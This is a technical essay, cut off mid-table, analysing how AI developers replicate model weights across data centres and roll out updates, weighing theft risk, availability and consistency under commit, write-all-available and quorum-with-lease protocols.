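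Customers can now also have the model run in their own buildings. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) describes a service in which the customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and runs the machines that serve Claude. Amazon names a bank, Akbank, and the oil company Petrobras among the organisations interested in it. The computation takes place inside the customer's data centre, so the weights have to be there too. Each installation serves only that customer or a group the customer chooses, so it gives thieves another place to steal the weights from but can't serve other users if a public region fails. If ten customers joined the five-site example on these terms, the yearly theft risk would rise from 4.9% to 14%, assuming their buildings were as secure as the developer's own. Amazon says it manages the infrastructure to the same security standards as its regions,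 but the surrounding building belongs to the customer.

Limited supplies of accelerators and power also lead developers to use more sites. Large models need scarce chips whose prices can vary noticeably between regions, so Modular advises operators to send work wherever accelerators are available and affordable. A developer that can't find enough chips or electricity in three places may have to use five.

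Distance to users is a weaker reason to hold the weights at more sites. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a site 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a tenth of a second. That delay is noticeable in a voice conversation but makes little difference to a written answer that takes several seconds to produce.

### What is public about the number of sites

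Anthropic sells Claude through several clouds. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed four platforms that Anthropic operates: its own API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model), one platform on AWS, one on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry. Google and Amazon each operate another. Anthropic's platform on Google Cloud became generally available in October (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*). Six platforms do not necessarily mean six sites, because two platforms may share a data centre and one may use many.

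Region lists are also easy to misread, because a region where customers can call a model may not hold its weights. In August 2026, AWS's documentation page *Claude Opus 5* listed 33 regions from which customers could call the model. Seventeen offered only global routing, which can send a request anywhere in the world. The other 16 also offered routing within a group of regions, such as those in the US and Canada. Only four (Northern Virginia, Ireland, Stockholm and Melbourne) offered to process a request entirely within the region. Those four must hold the weights, and others probably do too. The page does not give the number of buildings, accelerators or stored copies in each region, so outsiders can work out only a minimum number of copies.

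OpenAI's models on AWS work in a similar way. HKU SPACE's *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, a copy of an AWS article, explains that global routing picks a region with free capacity from those where the model is deployed. A company can therefore offer a model in a country without keeping the weights there. The UAE and Bahrain were on the Opus 5 list five months after the drone strikes, but only with global routing.

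The number of sites can also differ between models. AWS launched Claude Fable 5 in just two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, in June 2026. Anthropic's list from November has 16 active models and three that it planned to retire, though some of the names may share weights. A developer could keep its most dangerous model at two or three sites and offer less capable ones more widely. It also needs to track older models, because Google and Amazon set their own retirement dates for models on their platforms, so a model may stay at a partner's sites after Anthropic stops serving it.

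### Estimating the number of working copies

The number of working copies a site runs is roughly the number of accelerators serving the model divided by the number each copy needs. A copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro needs eight in NVIDIA's smallest H200 set-up. In Hao and colleagues' test of Kimi K2, a copy ran on four machines, which would be 32 accelerators if each machine had eight.

Suppose that each of the five example sites has 800 accelerators for its 1 TB model. If each working copy uses eight accelerators, a site runs 100 copies and the whole service runs 500. If each uses 32, the service runs 125. The true number could be anywhere between 125 and 500. Eight H200 chips have 1,128 GB of memory in total, so the weights would fit but leave little room for users' conversations. The Kimi test, however, used two bytes per parameter, which doubled the memory it needed. Any accelerators that are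 idle, under repair or running another model would reduce the number of copies.

These copies don't each add a term to the theft formula, because a thief who controls a site needs only one of them. But an intruder who gets into a single machine finds the whole model in accelerator memory if an instance fits on that machine, and only about a quarter of the weights if the instance is spread across four. Every working copy also has to be reloaded when the developer releases a new version, so the estimate roughly indicates how many separate reloads an update involves.

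### Keeping fewer usable copies

A developer can keep a standby site that holds encrypted weights without the key, which gives some of the benefit of an extra live site without creating another copy that a thief could use. If two live sites can each handle all the traffic, their failures are independent, and an outage lasts a day on average, both will be down together about once in 14 years, for around 12 hours. A standby could start answering requests within about 20 minutes of receiving the key, based on NVIDIA's loading time for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Except while the standby is running, the theft risk stays at about 2%, compared with 3% for three live sites.

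The standby still needs accelerators, though they can do other work in the meantime. The developer must also keep the key somewhere that will survive the outage, because the standby is useless if its key is at the two failed sites. Dividing the key among several places, as Herlihy and Tygar proposed, solves this if enough of those places are outside the live sites. The same arrangement suits old models, such as the retired ones whose weights Anthropic has committed to preserving, because nobody needs to load them at short notice.

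Another option is to send the weights to a site only when it needs them and erase them afterwards. Fetching 1 TB takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, and the site then has to load the model. If the weights are there for a tenth of the year, the risk of theft from that site might fall to a tenth of its year-round level. It will fall by less if intruders can get in beforehand and wait for the weights to arrive.

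Loading on demand suits predictable busy periods better than emergencies. AWS says that during the October 2025 outage, machines already running in Northern Virginia stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones for much of the 14 hours. Modular claims that in an outage like this every request to a model in the region fails, which does not fit well with AWS's account. Either way, a developer that waited for a failure before renting machines might have found none. It would have to reserve them in advance and keep them switched on, which removes much of the saving.

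The simplest option is to have fewer, larger sites. If the developer in the example closes two of its five sites and enlarges the other three, the yearly theft risk falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. The same security budget also leaves two-thirds more for each site, which might reduce the risk further. However, total capacity has to rise from 1,250 to 1,500 requests a second, and each remaining site must double from 250 to 500. That is only possible if the developer can get twice the power and accelerators at each site.

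## Read-one-write-all, which updates every copy or none

Extra sites also make a model harder to update if the developer wants every copy to change together. Under read-one-write-all (ROWA), if one of the five sites in the example can't update to version 8, all five stay on version 7.

### Releasing a version in two phases

Databases usually apply the rule through *two-phase commit*. A program called the coordinator first checks that every site can make the change, and only then orders it. Suppose that the developer runs the coordinator next to the master store. A release then has four steps:

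1. Each site downloads version 8, checks the files and, if it has room, loads them alongside version 7, which goes on answering requests.
2. The coordinator asks every site to prepare. A site that is ready stops answering from version 7, records on disk that it is ready, and votes yes. It can't withdraw that vote.
3. If all five sites vote yes, the coordinator records a commit on its own disk. If a site votes no or doesn't reply in time, it records an abort.
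4. The coordinator sends out the decision. After a commit the sites answer from version 8, and after an abort they go back to version 7. Each site confirms, and the coordinator keeps resending the decision to any that hasn't.

The records on disk let sites recover from crashes. If a site fails after voting yes, it reads its vote from disk when it restarts, and must find out whether the update was committed before it answers any requests.

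Fischer's lecture slides, *Replication and (Weaker) Consistency*, list high coordination overhead as a drawback of ROWA. When a database changes one number at a time, the coordination messages can use more resources than the change itself. A model release needs only four short messages per site, or 20 in the example, while the weights come to 5 TB, so the main overhead is the time spent waiting.

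### If the coordinator fails between the phases

Suppose the coordinator crashes after all five sites have voted yes. The sites can't tell whether it recorded a commit. A site can't safely go back to version 7, because another may already have received the order to commit and switched to version 8. It can't safely switch to version 8 either, because the coordinator may have recorded an abort after a vote arrived too late. The only safe course is to wait, and *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) identifies this blocking as the problem with the classic protocol.

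While a database waits for the coordinator to recover, only the items that the transaction touches stay locked. A model is a single item, so the whole service stops during the wait.

The sites can shorten the wait by querying each other. If one has received the decision, the rest can follow it, and if one hasn't voted yet, it can vote no and they can all abort. They are stuck when every site they can reach has voted yes and none has received the decision. *Consus* (2016), which describes a database spread over several data centres, notes that the protocol breaks down entirely if a server fails at the same time as the coordinator. The failed server may have been the only one to receive the decision.

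One remedy is three-phase commit, which adds a message between the vote and the commit. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that the sites always abort if the coordinator crashes before every site has acknowledged this message, and always commit if it crashes afterwards. But if the network splits at the wrong moment, sites on one side may commit while those on the other abort.

Gray and Lamport instead propose Paxos Commit, a protocol that uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as *F* + 1 are working. With three coordinators, each up 99% of the time and failing independently, too few are working only 0.03% of the time, compared with 1% for a single coordinator. The protocol sends more messages, which hardly matters for a model release. It doesn't help when a site is down, because every site must still agree to the release.

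### The guarantee, and why the sites still pause

Used this way, two-phase commit guarantees that once the coordinator has recorded the commit, every site on its list either answers from version 8 or doesn't answer. This is true even of a site that loses its connection after voting, because it stopped using version 7 before it voted. The guarantee doesn't cover copies that the developer left off the list, perhaps at a partner's data centre.

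The sites still don't change at the same instant, since the order reaches a nearby site before a distant one. Sending more messages can't fix this, because participants who act simultaneously must have common knowledge of the conditions for acting, as *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves. Each must know that the conditions hold, know that the others know it, and so on without end. A site that receives the commit order doesn't know whether the other sites have received it. If the others send acknowledgements, they don't know whether those arrived. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* concludes that practical distributed systems can't guarantee simultaneous action, and considers weaker goals such as acting within a fixed time of each other.

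The pause in step 2 makes the difference in timing harmless, because every site has stopped using version 7 before any site starts using version 8. If version 8 is already in accelerator memory, the pause only has to last for one round trip to the farthest site. For a site 20,000 kilometres away, that is about 0.2 seconds, and 200 requests have to wait. Sites also have to finish or cancel the answers they have already started, which may take longer. If the accelerators have room for only one version, the pause also has to cover loading version 8. NVIDIA allows 15 to 20 minutes to load DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a pause that long would hold up about a million requests.

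An agreed switching time avoids most of the pause. The coordinator's request to prepare could set the switch for 14:00, and the sites would go on serving version 7 until then. At 14:00, a site that has received the commit order switches, while a site that voted yes but has received no decision stops answering. This depends on the sites' clocks agreeing, because a site whose clock is 50 milliseconds slow answers about ten requests with version 7 after the others have switched. To prevent this, every site can pause at 14:00 for as long as the largest possible clock error.

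A developer who can accept sites briefly serving a mix of old and new weights needs neither. Each site switches when it receives the order, and the developer treats the release as complete once the last site confirms. The guarantee that all sites use the same weights then starts at that confirmation instead of at the commit.

### Why every added site makes updates more fragile

Let *p* be the chance that a given site is up when the coordinator asks for votes. If failures are independent, the chance that two sites are both up is *p* × *p*, and the chance that all *n* are up is

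*pⁿ*

Under read-one-write-all (ROWA), an update fails if any copy is down. *Taurus Database* (2024) derives this from a more general case, in which a write needs *N*_W of *N* copies and fails once *N* − *N*_W + 1 are down. A ROWA write needs every copy, so *N*_W equals *N* and one failure is enough to block it. Reads fail only when every copy is down.

| Sites | Chance that no site can answer | Chance that an update can go ahead | Days a year when an update would have to wait |
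|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 98.0% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 97.0% | 10.8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 95.1% | 17.9 |
| 10 | Practically zero | 90.4% | 34.9 |
| 20 | Practically zero | 81.8% | 66.5 |

Adding a site makes reads more reliable but updates more likely to fail. Fischer points out that under ROWA, writes are less available than with no replication. A developer with five sites and twelve releases a year has a 45% chance that at least one release runs into an outage, and with twenty sites the chance rises to 91%.

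The sites must also be reachable. *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (2023) counts a write-all operation as failed if even one connection to a copy is faulty. If each site's link to the coordinator also works 99% of the time, *p* falls to about 98%, and writes to five sites succeed only as often as writes to ten sites with perfect links. The coordinator must be running too. If it is as reliable as a site, the original 95.1% falls to 94.1%.

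If all five sites always went down together, an update could go ahead 99% of the time. Assuming that sites fail independently therefore makes updates seem less available than they would be in practice, although it makes reads seem more available.

The length of the wait depends on how long each outage lasts, which the formula leaves out. A site is up 99% of the time whether it fails once a year for three and a half days or every day for 14 minutes. A release that arrives during an outage waits nearly two days on average in the first case and about seven minutes in the second. For a developer choosing sites under this rule, quick recovery may matter more than the uptime percentage.

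### When a blocked release does harm

Most releases can wait a day, but delaying a safety fine-tune may leave the old version doing harm. Suppose one site is down for a day and the other four have the spare capacity to carry its traffic. Under read-one-write-all, the four can't switch to the new version until the fifth is back, so they answer the day's 86.4 million requests with version 7. If the fine-tune should make the model refuse one request in a million, version 7 gives about 86 harmful answers, all from sites that were ready to switch.

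Under ROWA, one offline site also blocks updates at every other site. An attacker could therefore keep a flaw unpatched across the whole service by taking one site offline. The AWS facilities that drones hit in March 2026 faced a prolonged recovery, and a developer who had a copy there and followed the rule strictly could not have released an update anywhere until the recovery ended.

In practice the developer would take the site off the list, but would then have to make sure that it doesn't come back and start serving version 7 again. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an orderly way to change the list for a training cluster. The coordinator activates the new list only after every remaining member has acknowledged that it is prepared and every departing member has acknowledged its retirement. That works for planned removals, but a site that has crashed can't acknowledge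 anything. *How to Select a Replication Protocol* (Jiménez-Peris, Patiño-Martínez and colleagues) calls ROWA naive when it needs every replica, and uses the variant that skips failed sites for its comparison.

Blocking is still right when a mixture of versions would be worse than a delay. Suppose version 8 contains much more knowledge of biology than version 7, and the developer relies on a new classifier to stop dangerous questions. If each site has its own gateway and any gateway can forward a request to any site, no site should serve version 8 until every gateway has the classifier. The developer can first release the classifier to all sites under ROWA, and then release the model.

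ROWA also lets a developer know when it is safe to publish the details of a flaw. If one of five sites still runs the old version and requests go to sites at random, a user who repeats a forbidden request ten times has an 89% chance of reaching that site at least once. The fix needn't wait for the last site, since four fixed sites are better than none, but the announcement should wait until all five are fixed.

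A mixture of versions can also break long tasks. An AI agent may send hundreds of requests during one job, and if the two versions format their instructions to other software differently, a job that moves between sites may fail halfway. In that case, a day's delay probably does less harm than the broken jobs.

### The same choice in reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning counterpart of ROWA is the synchronous weight update. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, the trainer stops adjusting the model and every engine stops generating text until all the engines have the complete new version. The slowest engine determines how long the pause lasts.

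Their end-to-end test used a 30-billion-parameter model, with 16 GPUs for training and 16 for generating. They compared the standard method in veRL, an open-source training framework, with their own faster transfer system in four configurations.

| | Standard method | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update | 6.89–7.20 seconds | 1.03–1.26 seconds |
| Blocked GPU time per update | 109–113 GPU-seconds | 13–19 GPU-seconds |

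The shorter pauses let the system process 5.49–6.71% more text per second. The gain is much smaller than the speed-up because the system spends most of its time generating text and training. Each update paused every generating GPU even though the training run was asynchronous, meaning that the trainer could learn from text produced by earlier versions of the model.

The pauses can take up much more of the total. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports a production workload at Meta in which GPUs spent up to 27% of the time stalled on weight transfers. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a mock trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs at ByteDance. With a standard broadcast, all 1,024 were idle for 5.3 seconds, although the transfer would have taken 2.6 seconds at full network speed. Only 256 needed the new weights before they could continue. When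 each engine fetched the weights for itself, those 256 waited 3.1 seconds on average and the rest didn't wait, which cut the idle time from about 5,400 GPU-seconds to about 800.

ByteDance's earlier systems also had a form of the blocking problem. The controlling program sent all engines a stop command. One engine locked its weights for the update while a newly started engine was waiting to read them. The new engine therefore couldn't respond to the command, and the controlling program waited indefinitely. Ye and colleagues also warn that with the standard broadcast, the entire cluster crashes if any one machine fails.

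With asynchronous updates, engines don't all have to stop at once. Each keeps generating with its old weights while the new ones arrive, and different engines may switch at different times. Asynchronous updates aren't always faster, though. On Meta's fast network, Jiang and colleagues measured an average stall of 137.5 milliseconds per GPU for a fully synchronous update and 609.1 milliseconds for a fully asynchronous one, because the asynchronous method passes the weights through host memory. They expect background transfer to do better between separate clusters or over slower networks, conditions closer to those between data centres on different continents.

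Since the engines no longer keep in step, the trainer needs a limit on how far behind they can be. *DORA* (2026) states the usual condition as

*v*(trainer) − *v*(engine) ≤ *K*

where *v* is the version number and *K* the largest lag that the trainer accepts. In the training of the Motif 3 model, *K* was one step. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the system labelled each piece of text with the version that produced it, discarded anything older than the limit and adjusted the weight of the rest to correct for the difference between versions. A single long answer can span several updates. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes another training system, warns that nothing limits how many updates may interrupt a long request.

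Old versions are harder to tolerate at public sites, because a developer can't take back an answer that a user has read, whereas a trainer can discard text from an old version before it has any effect. When a training cluster pauses for seven seconds, the developer loses some computing time, but the same pause in the example leaves 7,000 people or programs waiting for a reply.

The same limit *K* can leave a public site out of date for much longer than an engine used in training. Ye and colleagues say that updates in training usually come a few minutes to a few tens of minutes apart, so an engine one version behind is less than an hour out of date. If a developer releases a version every 30 days, a site one version behind could keep serving a model with a known flaw for a month.

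## Write-all-available, which updates the copies it can reach

Under write-all-available (WAA), a site that is down doesn't delay a release. If the fifth site in the example is down when the developer releases version 8, the other four switch to the new version immediately, and the fifth updates when it comes back. Under read-one-write-all, version 7 gave about 86 extra harmful answers when a safety fine-tune arrived during a day-long outage. WAA would prevent all of them, provided the fifth site really is down.

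### Writing, reading and returning

Besides writing to every reachable copy and reading from any working one, the rule has a third part, recovery, which Pâris and Long (1990) include in *The Performance of Available Copy Protocols for the Management of Replicated Data*. A site that returns after a failure must compare its copy with a current one, and fetch the new version if its own is older, before it answers any requests. The rule works because only a site that has been down can have missed a release.

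A site serving a model can usually return to service quickly after an outage. It first compares its version number with another site's. With twelve releases a year, a short outage rarely includes one, so the site usually only has to reload the copy it already has. If it has missed any releases, it needs about half an hour to fetch and load the current version, however many it missed. A site that missed versions 8 and 9 needs only version 10, because each version replaces the whole model.

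The publisher also has to know which sites are working. *Available Copies* (2017) describes a system where a naming service keeps a list of them. A writer waits a fixed time for every copy on the list to reply. If some don't, the writer must confirm that they have failed. If one of them replies after all, the writer abandons the update and tries again.

A returning site can miss a release that is sent after it checks the current version but before it rejoins the list of available copies. Suppose site 5 comes back at 12:00, checks with site 1, and finds that version 7 is current. At 12:01 the publisher sends version 8 to the four sites on its list. At 12:02 site 5 joins the list and starts serving version 7, possibly until the next release. Bernstein and Goodman (1983), in *The Failure and Recovery Problem for Replicated Databases*, prevent this by updating the copy and listing it as available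 in a single transaction, called INCLUDE. Each release must then come either before or after the whole transaction. If it comes before, site 5 must fetch it, and if it comes after, the publisher sends it to site 5 along with the others. A matching transaction, EXCLUDE, takes a failed copy off the list.

### When every site has failed

After a total failure, the first site to restart has no working site to check its version against. Suppose site 1 fails on Monday while running version 7. On Tuesday the developer releases version 8 to the other four sites, which all fail on Wednesday. Site 1 restarts first, on Thursday, with a complete, undamaged copy of version 7 and no record of version 8.

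In a database, site 1 would have to wait until the system found the last site to fail. That site was up for every write, so it certainly holds the newest version. Sites that failed earlier may hold it too, but their copies don't show whether another write came after they went down.

Skeen's *Determining the Last Process to Fail* shows how to find the site that failed last. Each site keeps a record on disk of the failures it learns about. After a total failure, the returning sites pool their records and rule out every site recorded as failed, since the site that made the record must have outlasted it. The remaining sites are the candidates, and the search ends when all of them have returned.

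Suppose the five sites failed in order from 1 to 5, and each recorded every earlier failure. If site 5 returns first, its record rules out the other four as the last to fail, so it can start serving alone. If site 4 returns first, it can rule out sites 1, 2 and 3 but not site 5, so it must wait for site 5 even if the other three come back. Skeen proves that no procedure can identify the full set of sites that failed last any sooner. Sites can fail at the same time, so this set may have several members, and any one of them is enough to resume service.

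If site 4 never tried to contact site 1, its records may not show that site 1 failed. Site 1 then stays among the candidates, and the system could mistake its old copy for a current one. Skeen gives a stricter test that avoids this error, but it may have to wait for many more sites to return.

Pâris and Long also study a "naive" version of the rule that keeps no failure records and, after a total failure, waits for every site to return. If repair times are random and independent, as their model assumes, and a repair takes a day on average, the first of five failed sites returns after about five hours, the site that failed last returns after a day, and all five are back after about 2.3 days. They still defend the naive version, arguing that total failures are rare and usually come from something like a power cut, which stops all the sites at once, so detailed records would show only that every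 site failed together.

One compromise is to attach to each write a list of the sites that received the previous one. A returning site uses these lists to work out which other sites it has to wait for. The lists take little work to maintain, but they go out of date between writes, so the method works best when writes are frequent. With monthly releases, a list could miss several weeks of failures.

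A model developer can usually avoid the search because a model, unlike a database, has a publisher that can record the current version separately from the sites' copies. If the record lists version 8 as current, any site with version 8 can start serving, regardless of which site failed last. The record is tiny, so the developer can keep it in several places away from the serving sites. If an outage also made every copy of the record unavailable, someone at the company would probably remember the last release, but the sites would have to wait for that person to confirm it.

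### How the rule compares with voting

Jiménez-Peris and colleagues needed a shared database for a bioinformatics computing cluster and expected quorums to work better than WAA. In 2001 they compared WAA with three quorum rules. Under the majority rule, a write goes to more than half of the sites and a read consults at least half. The tree rule arranges the sites in levels, with a single site at the top. A write goes to the top site, most of the sites directly below it, most of the sites directly below each of those, and so on down, while a read normally needs only the top site. The grid rule arranges the sites in rows and columns. A read consults one site in each column, and a write involves every site in one column and one site in each of the others.

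If each site is up with probability *p*, independently of the others, WAA can both read and write as long as one of *n* sites is up. Its availability is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an odd number of sites, a majority needs at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them. Its availability is the sum of

C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

for every *i* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* sites are up.

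Jiménez-Peris and colleagues plotted availability for sites that are up 90% of the time. Under WAA, each added site made the system ten times less likely to be unavailable. The majority rule needed four more sites for the same gain. The grid improved only slightly as it grew. The tree stayed close to the 90% of a single site, because a write can't go ahead when the top site is down.

The table applies the two formulas to sites that are up 90% and 99% of the time.

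| Sites | WAA blocked, 90% sites | Majority blocked, 90% sites | WAA blocked, 99% sites | Majority blocked, 99% sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 36 | 1 in a million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 117 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 82 million |

In the five-site example, an update fails under WAA only if all five sites are down, which has a 1 in 10 billion chance of happening. The chance of failure is about 1 in 100,000 if the update needs a majority of sites, and about 1 in 20 if it needs every site.

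The comparison also covered scale-out, the capacity of the whole system divided by the capacity of one site. If *w* is the share of operations that are writes, and a write takes as much work as a read, the scale-out is

WAA: *n* / (1 + *w*(*n* − 1))

Majority, for an even number of sites: 2*n* / (*n* + 2*w*)

With ten sites and 20% writes, WAA gives the capacity of 3.6 sites and the majority rule gives 1.9. The majority rule gives more capacity only when more than half of all operations are writes. With almost no writes, WAA gives the full capacity of all *n* sites, while the majority rule gives the capacity of two sites regardless of *n*, because every read occupies half of the sites.

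A model service is close to that extreme. One assumption of the formula doesn't hold, since loading a new version takes far more work than answering a prompt. But even if releases take a site out of service for 20 minutes a month, it loses less than 0.05% of its time. The extra work of a majority read is also avoidable, because sites can compare version numbers instead of all running the prompt.

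Jiménez-Peris and colleagues concluded that WAA was the best choice for a wide range of applications on clusters, and simpler to build than the quorum rules. They kept that conclusion in the journal version, *Are quorums an alternative for data replication?* (2003). Pâris and Long had already proved that, as long as sites take less time to repair than to fail, data with *n* copies under WAA is more available than data with 2*n* copies under majority voting. Under that condition, data at five sites under WAA is more available than data at ten under a majority rule, and the ten sites would also have nearly twice the theft risk.

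I doubt the difference in availability matters much for a model, though. A chance of 1 in 100,000 amounts to about five minutes a year in which the developer couldn't release an update. WAA cuts that to a few thousandths of a second. But if a shared cause also stops all the sites for 53 minutes a year, the totals are 58 minutes for a majority and 53 for WAA.

The formulas also assume that any working site can accept a write, but only the publisher can issue a new version of a model. If the master store is up 99% of the time, its downtime blocks releases for 3.7 days a year under either rule. A developer who wants to release fixes at any hour would do better to start by adding a second master store, despite the added theft risk.

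### A site that is cut off but still running

Both studies assume that a failed site stops completely and that the rest of the system finds out. Pâris and Long call easy detection of failures the most controversial assumption behind the original form of the rule. The usual method is a time-out, which treats a site as failed if it doesn't reply within a set period. But Herlihy points out in *Concurrency versus Availability* that a reply may be missing because the message or the reply was lost, because the site crashed, or because the site is just slow.

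A longer time-out gives slow sites time to finish but delays the release. In the example, a site needs 13 minutes to download version 8 over a 10-gigabit link, so a publisher that gives each site ten minutes to confirm the download would count five healthy sites as failed. The publisher could instead ask each site for a short message every few seconds, but that would show only that the machine sending it was working.

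No choice of time-out removes the problem. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, state that crashes cannot be reliably detected in an asynchronous system, where there is no upper limit on how long a message may take. They also show that such a system can imitate clean failures so that no process inside it can tell the difference. This helps a database whose processes deal only with each other, but a language model's users are outside the system and can keep using a site that the other sites have declared failed.

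A site can also partly fail. The program that downloads new versions may crash while the machines that answer prompts keep running, so the publisher gets no reply and users notice nothing.

A network partition has the same effect on a whole site. WAA's designers knew that it has no protection against this. Herlihy says that the copies in SDD-1, ISIS and Circus, which used variants of the rule, no longer behaved like a single copy under a partition. Pâris and Long assume in their model that partitions don't occur, which they say is reasonable when all the copies are on one segment of a local network. They warn that this assumption rules out many set-ups in which gateways separate the copies, unless the system can find and repair the resulting inconsistencies. Data centres on different continents fall well outside the conditions under which they found WAA so reliable.

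Suppose the fifth site loses its connection to the publisher for a day, while nearby users can still reach it. The publisher sends version 8 to the other four sites, gets no reply from the fifth, and removes it from the list. Every site on the list now has version 8, so the publisher reports the update as complete. During that day, the fifth site answers 17.3 million requests with version 7. At the earlier rate of one harmful answer per million requests, about 17 of its answers are harmful.

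That is still better than the 86 under read-one-write-all, but there the developer knows that the fix is not yet in force. Under write-all-available, the developer believes that the old version is gone, and may publish the details of the flaw, lift a temporary block on suspicious accounts or tell a regulator that the problem is over.

This need not be rare. If each site's link to the publisher works 99% of the time, and users can reach a site when the publisher can't, there is a 4.9% chance at any moment that at least one of the five sites is up but cut off from the publisher. A developer who makes twelve releases a year then has a 45% chance of wrongly reporting at least one of them as complete. Read-one-write-all would have blocked each of those releases, which is inconvenient but hard to overlook. The 1 in 10 billion figure is therefore a poor measure of whether users are protected.

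Jiménez-Peris and colleagues answer the objection about partitions by letting only the part of a divided network that contains a quorum continue. They say this hardly changes how WAA behaves, which seems too generous. If the quorum is a majority of all the sites, WAA has to stop whenever fewer than three of the five are connected, and it loses its availability advantage over the majority rule. A site cut off from the quorum must also detect this and stop answering, which requires a separate mechanism, such as a permission that expires.

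The false report is easier to prevent than the partition. The publisher can still send the update under WAA but call it complete only when every site has confirmed either that it has version 8 or that it has stopped serving. It should treat a site that doesn't reply as possibly still running version 7. In the example, the developer would report that four sites have the fix and that the state of the fifth is unknown. Confirmation should come from the machines that answer users, since a site can have version 8 on disk while still serving version 7 from memory.

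### Two updates that miss each other

WAA can also go wrong when every failure is clean and the system detects it at once. Bernstein and Goodman show this with a database that has two items, *x* and *y*. Sites *a* and *b* have copies of *x*, and sites *c* and *d* have copies of *y*. One transaction, T1, reads *x* and then writes *y*. The other, T2, reads *y* and then writes *x*. They run at about the same time:

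1. T1 reads *x* at site *a*, and T2 reads *y* at site *d*.
2. Sites *a* and *d* fail.
3. T1 writes *y* to every working site that has a copy, which now means only *c*.
4. T2 writes *x* to every working site that has a copy, which now means only *b*.

Both transactions followed the rule, since each read a working copy and wrote to all the working copies. But if they had run one after the other on a database with a single copy of each item, the second would have read what the first had written. Here each read a value that the other was about to replace. Locks don't prevent this, because T1 used only the copies at *a* and *c* and T2 used only those at *b* and *d*, so their locks never conflicted.

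A single publisher that releases a single item can't get into this situation. The counterexample requires two writers, each reading the item the other is changing. A publisher takes each new version from its own master store, without reading a copy at any site, and makes one release at a time. The developer must ensure that there is only one publisher, however. If a backup mistakenly registers a crash of the main publisher and takes over, there are two writers, and they could send out different models that are both labelled version 9.

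The problem returns when the weights, classifier and system prompt are separate items owned by different teams. Suppose version 7 of the weights refuses dangerous biology questions, and a strict classifier also blocks them. The weights team wants to release version 8, which refuses fewer harmless questions and relies on the classifier to stop the dangerous ones, so it checks at site *a* that the strict classifier is running. The classifier team wants to release a looser classifier because the model already refuses dangerous questions, so it checks at site *d* that version 7 is running. Both sites then fail, and each team sends its change to every site it can reach. The remaining sites end up running version 8 with the looser classifier, although version 8 depends on the strict one.

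If site *a* had stayed up, the weights team's lock on the classifier there would have made the classifier team wait. Teams that don't use locks, which may well be the normal case, can have the same problem without any site failing.

Bernstein and Goodman fit failures into the same order as the updates, using the EXCLUDE transactions. The weights team read the classifier at site *a*, so its update must come before the removal of *a*. The classifier team skipped site *a* because it had failed, so its update must come after that removal, and therefore after the weights update. The same reasoning about site *d* puts the classifier update first. These two orders contradict each other, so the system has to reject one of the updates. *Available Copies* describes a simpler check, in which the writer confirms, just before an update takes effect, that every copy it used is still up and every copy it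 skipped is still down. The weights team would find that site *a* was down and have to start again.

Updating items separately can cause trouble even with one publisher. Suppose the developer has tested version 8 together with a new classifier and a new system prompt, and sends out the prompt on Monday, the classifier on Tuesday and the weights on Wednesday. A site that is cut off only on Tuesday gets the new prompt and weights without the classifier. If the site never restarts, it may not detect the missed update, and a check of its weights will find the right version.

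With three items that can each be old or new, a site can be in any of eight states, and the developer may have tested only two of those states. If the version record names all three items together, they count as one item again, and a site that has only two of the three new items is out of date.

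## Stopping a cut-off site from serving an old version

Under write-all-available (WAA), a site that loses contact with the publisher can keep serving users an old version, and the publisher can't tell it to stop. The remedy is to let each site serve a version only under a *lease*, a time-limited permission that the site has to renew against the version record. A small group of machines keeps this record and changes it by majority vote. A site that can't renew its lease stops answering users when the lease runs out.

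### Keeping the version record by majority vote

If one machine held the record, its failure would stop every site from renewing. With several machines, one of them may hold an outdated entry. Gifford (1979), in *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data*, solved this problem for shared files. In the simplest form of his method, each of *n* machines has one vote. A change must reach *w* machines (the write quorum), and a reader must ask *r* machines (the read quorum). Two conditions keep the record consistent:

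*r* + *w* > *n*

2*w* > *n*

The first condition is that every read quorum shares at least one machine with every write quorum, so a reader always finds the latest entry. Each entry has a counter that goes up with every change, and the reader uses the entry with the highest count. The counter has to be separate from the model's version number, because a rollback from version 8 to version 7 is also a change. Ahamad and colleagues add the second condition, that any two write quorums share a machine, so that machine can reject the second of two conflicting changes.

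Suppose five machines keep the record. If a write needs three machines (*w* = 3) and a read needs two (*r* = 2), the publisher could write version 8 to machines 1, 2 and 3 while a site reads from machines 4 and 5 and renews its lease on version 7. If a write needs two machines (*w* = 2) and a read needs four (*r* = 4), the main publisher could write version 9 to machines 1 and 2 while a backup publisher, started by mistake, writes a different version 9 to machines 3 and 4. Requiring three machines for both writes and reads prevents both errors.

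Other settings also meet the conditions, but as Herlihy explains, a smaller quorum for one operation requires a larger one for the other. The table assumes that each of the five machines is up 99% of the time and fails independently of the others.

| Read quorum | Write quorum | Time a year when no site can renew | Time a year when the publisher can't change the record |
|---|---|---|---|
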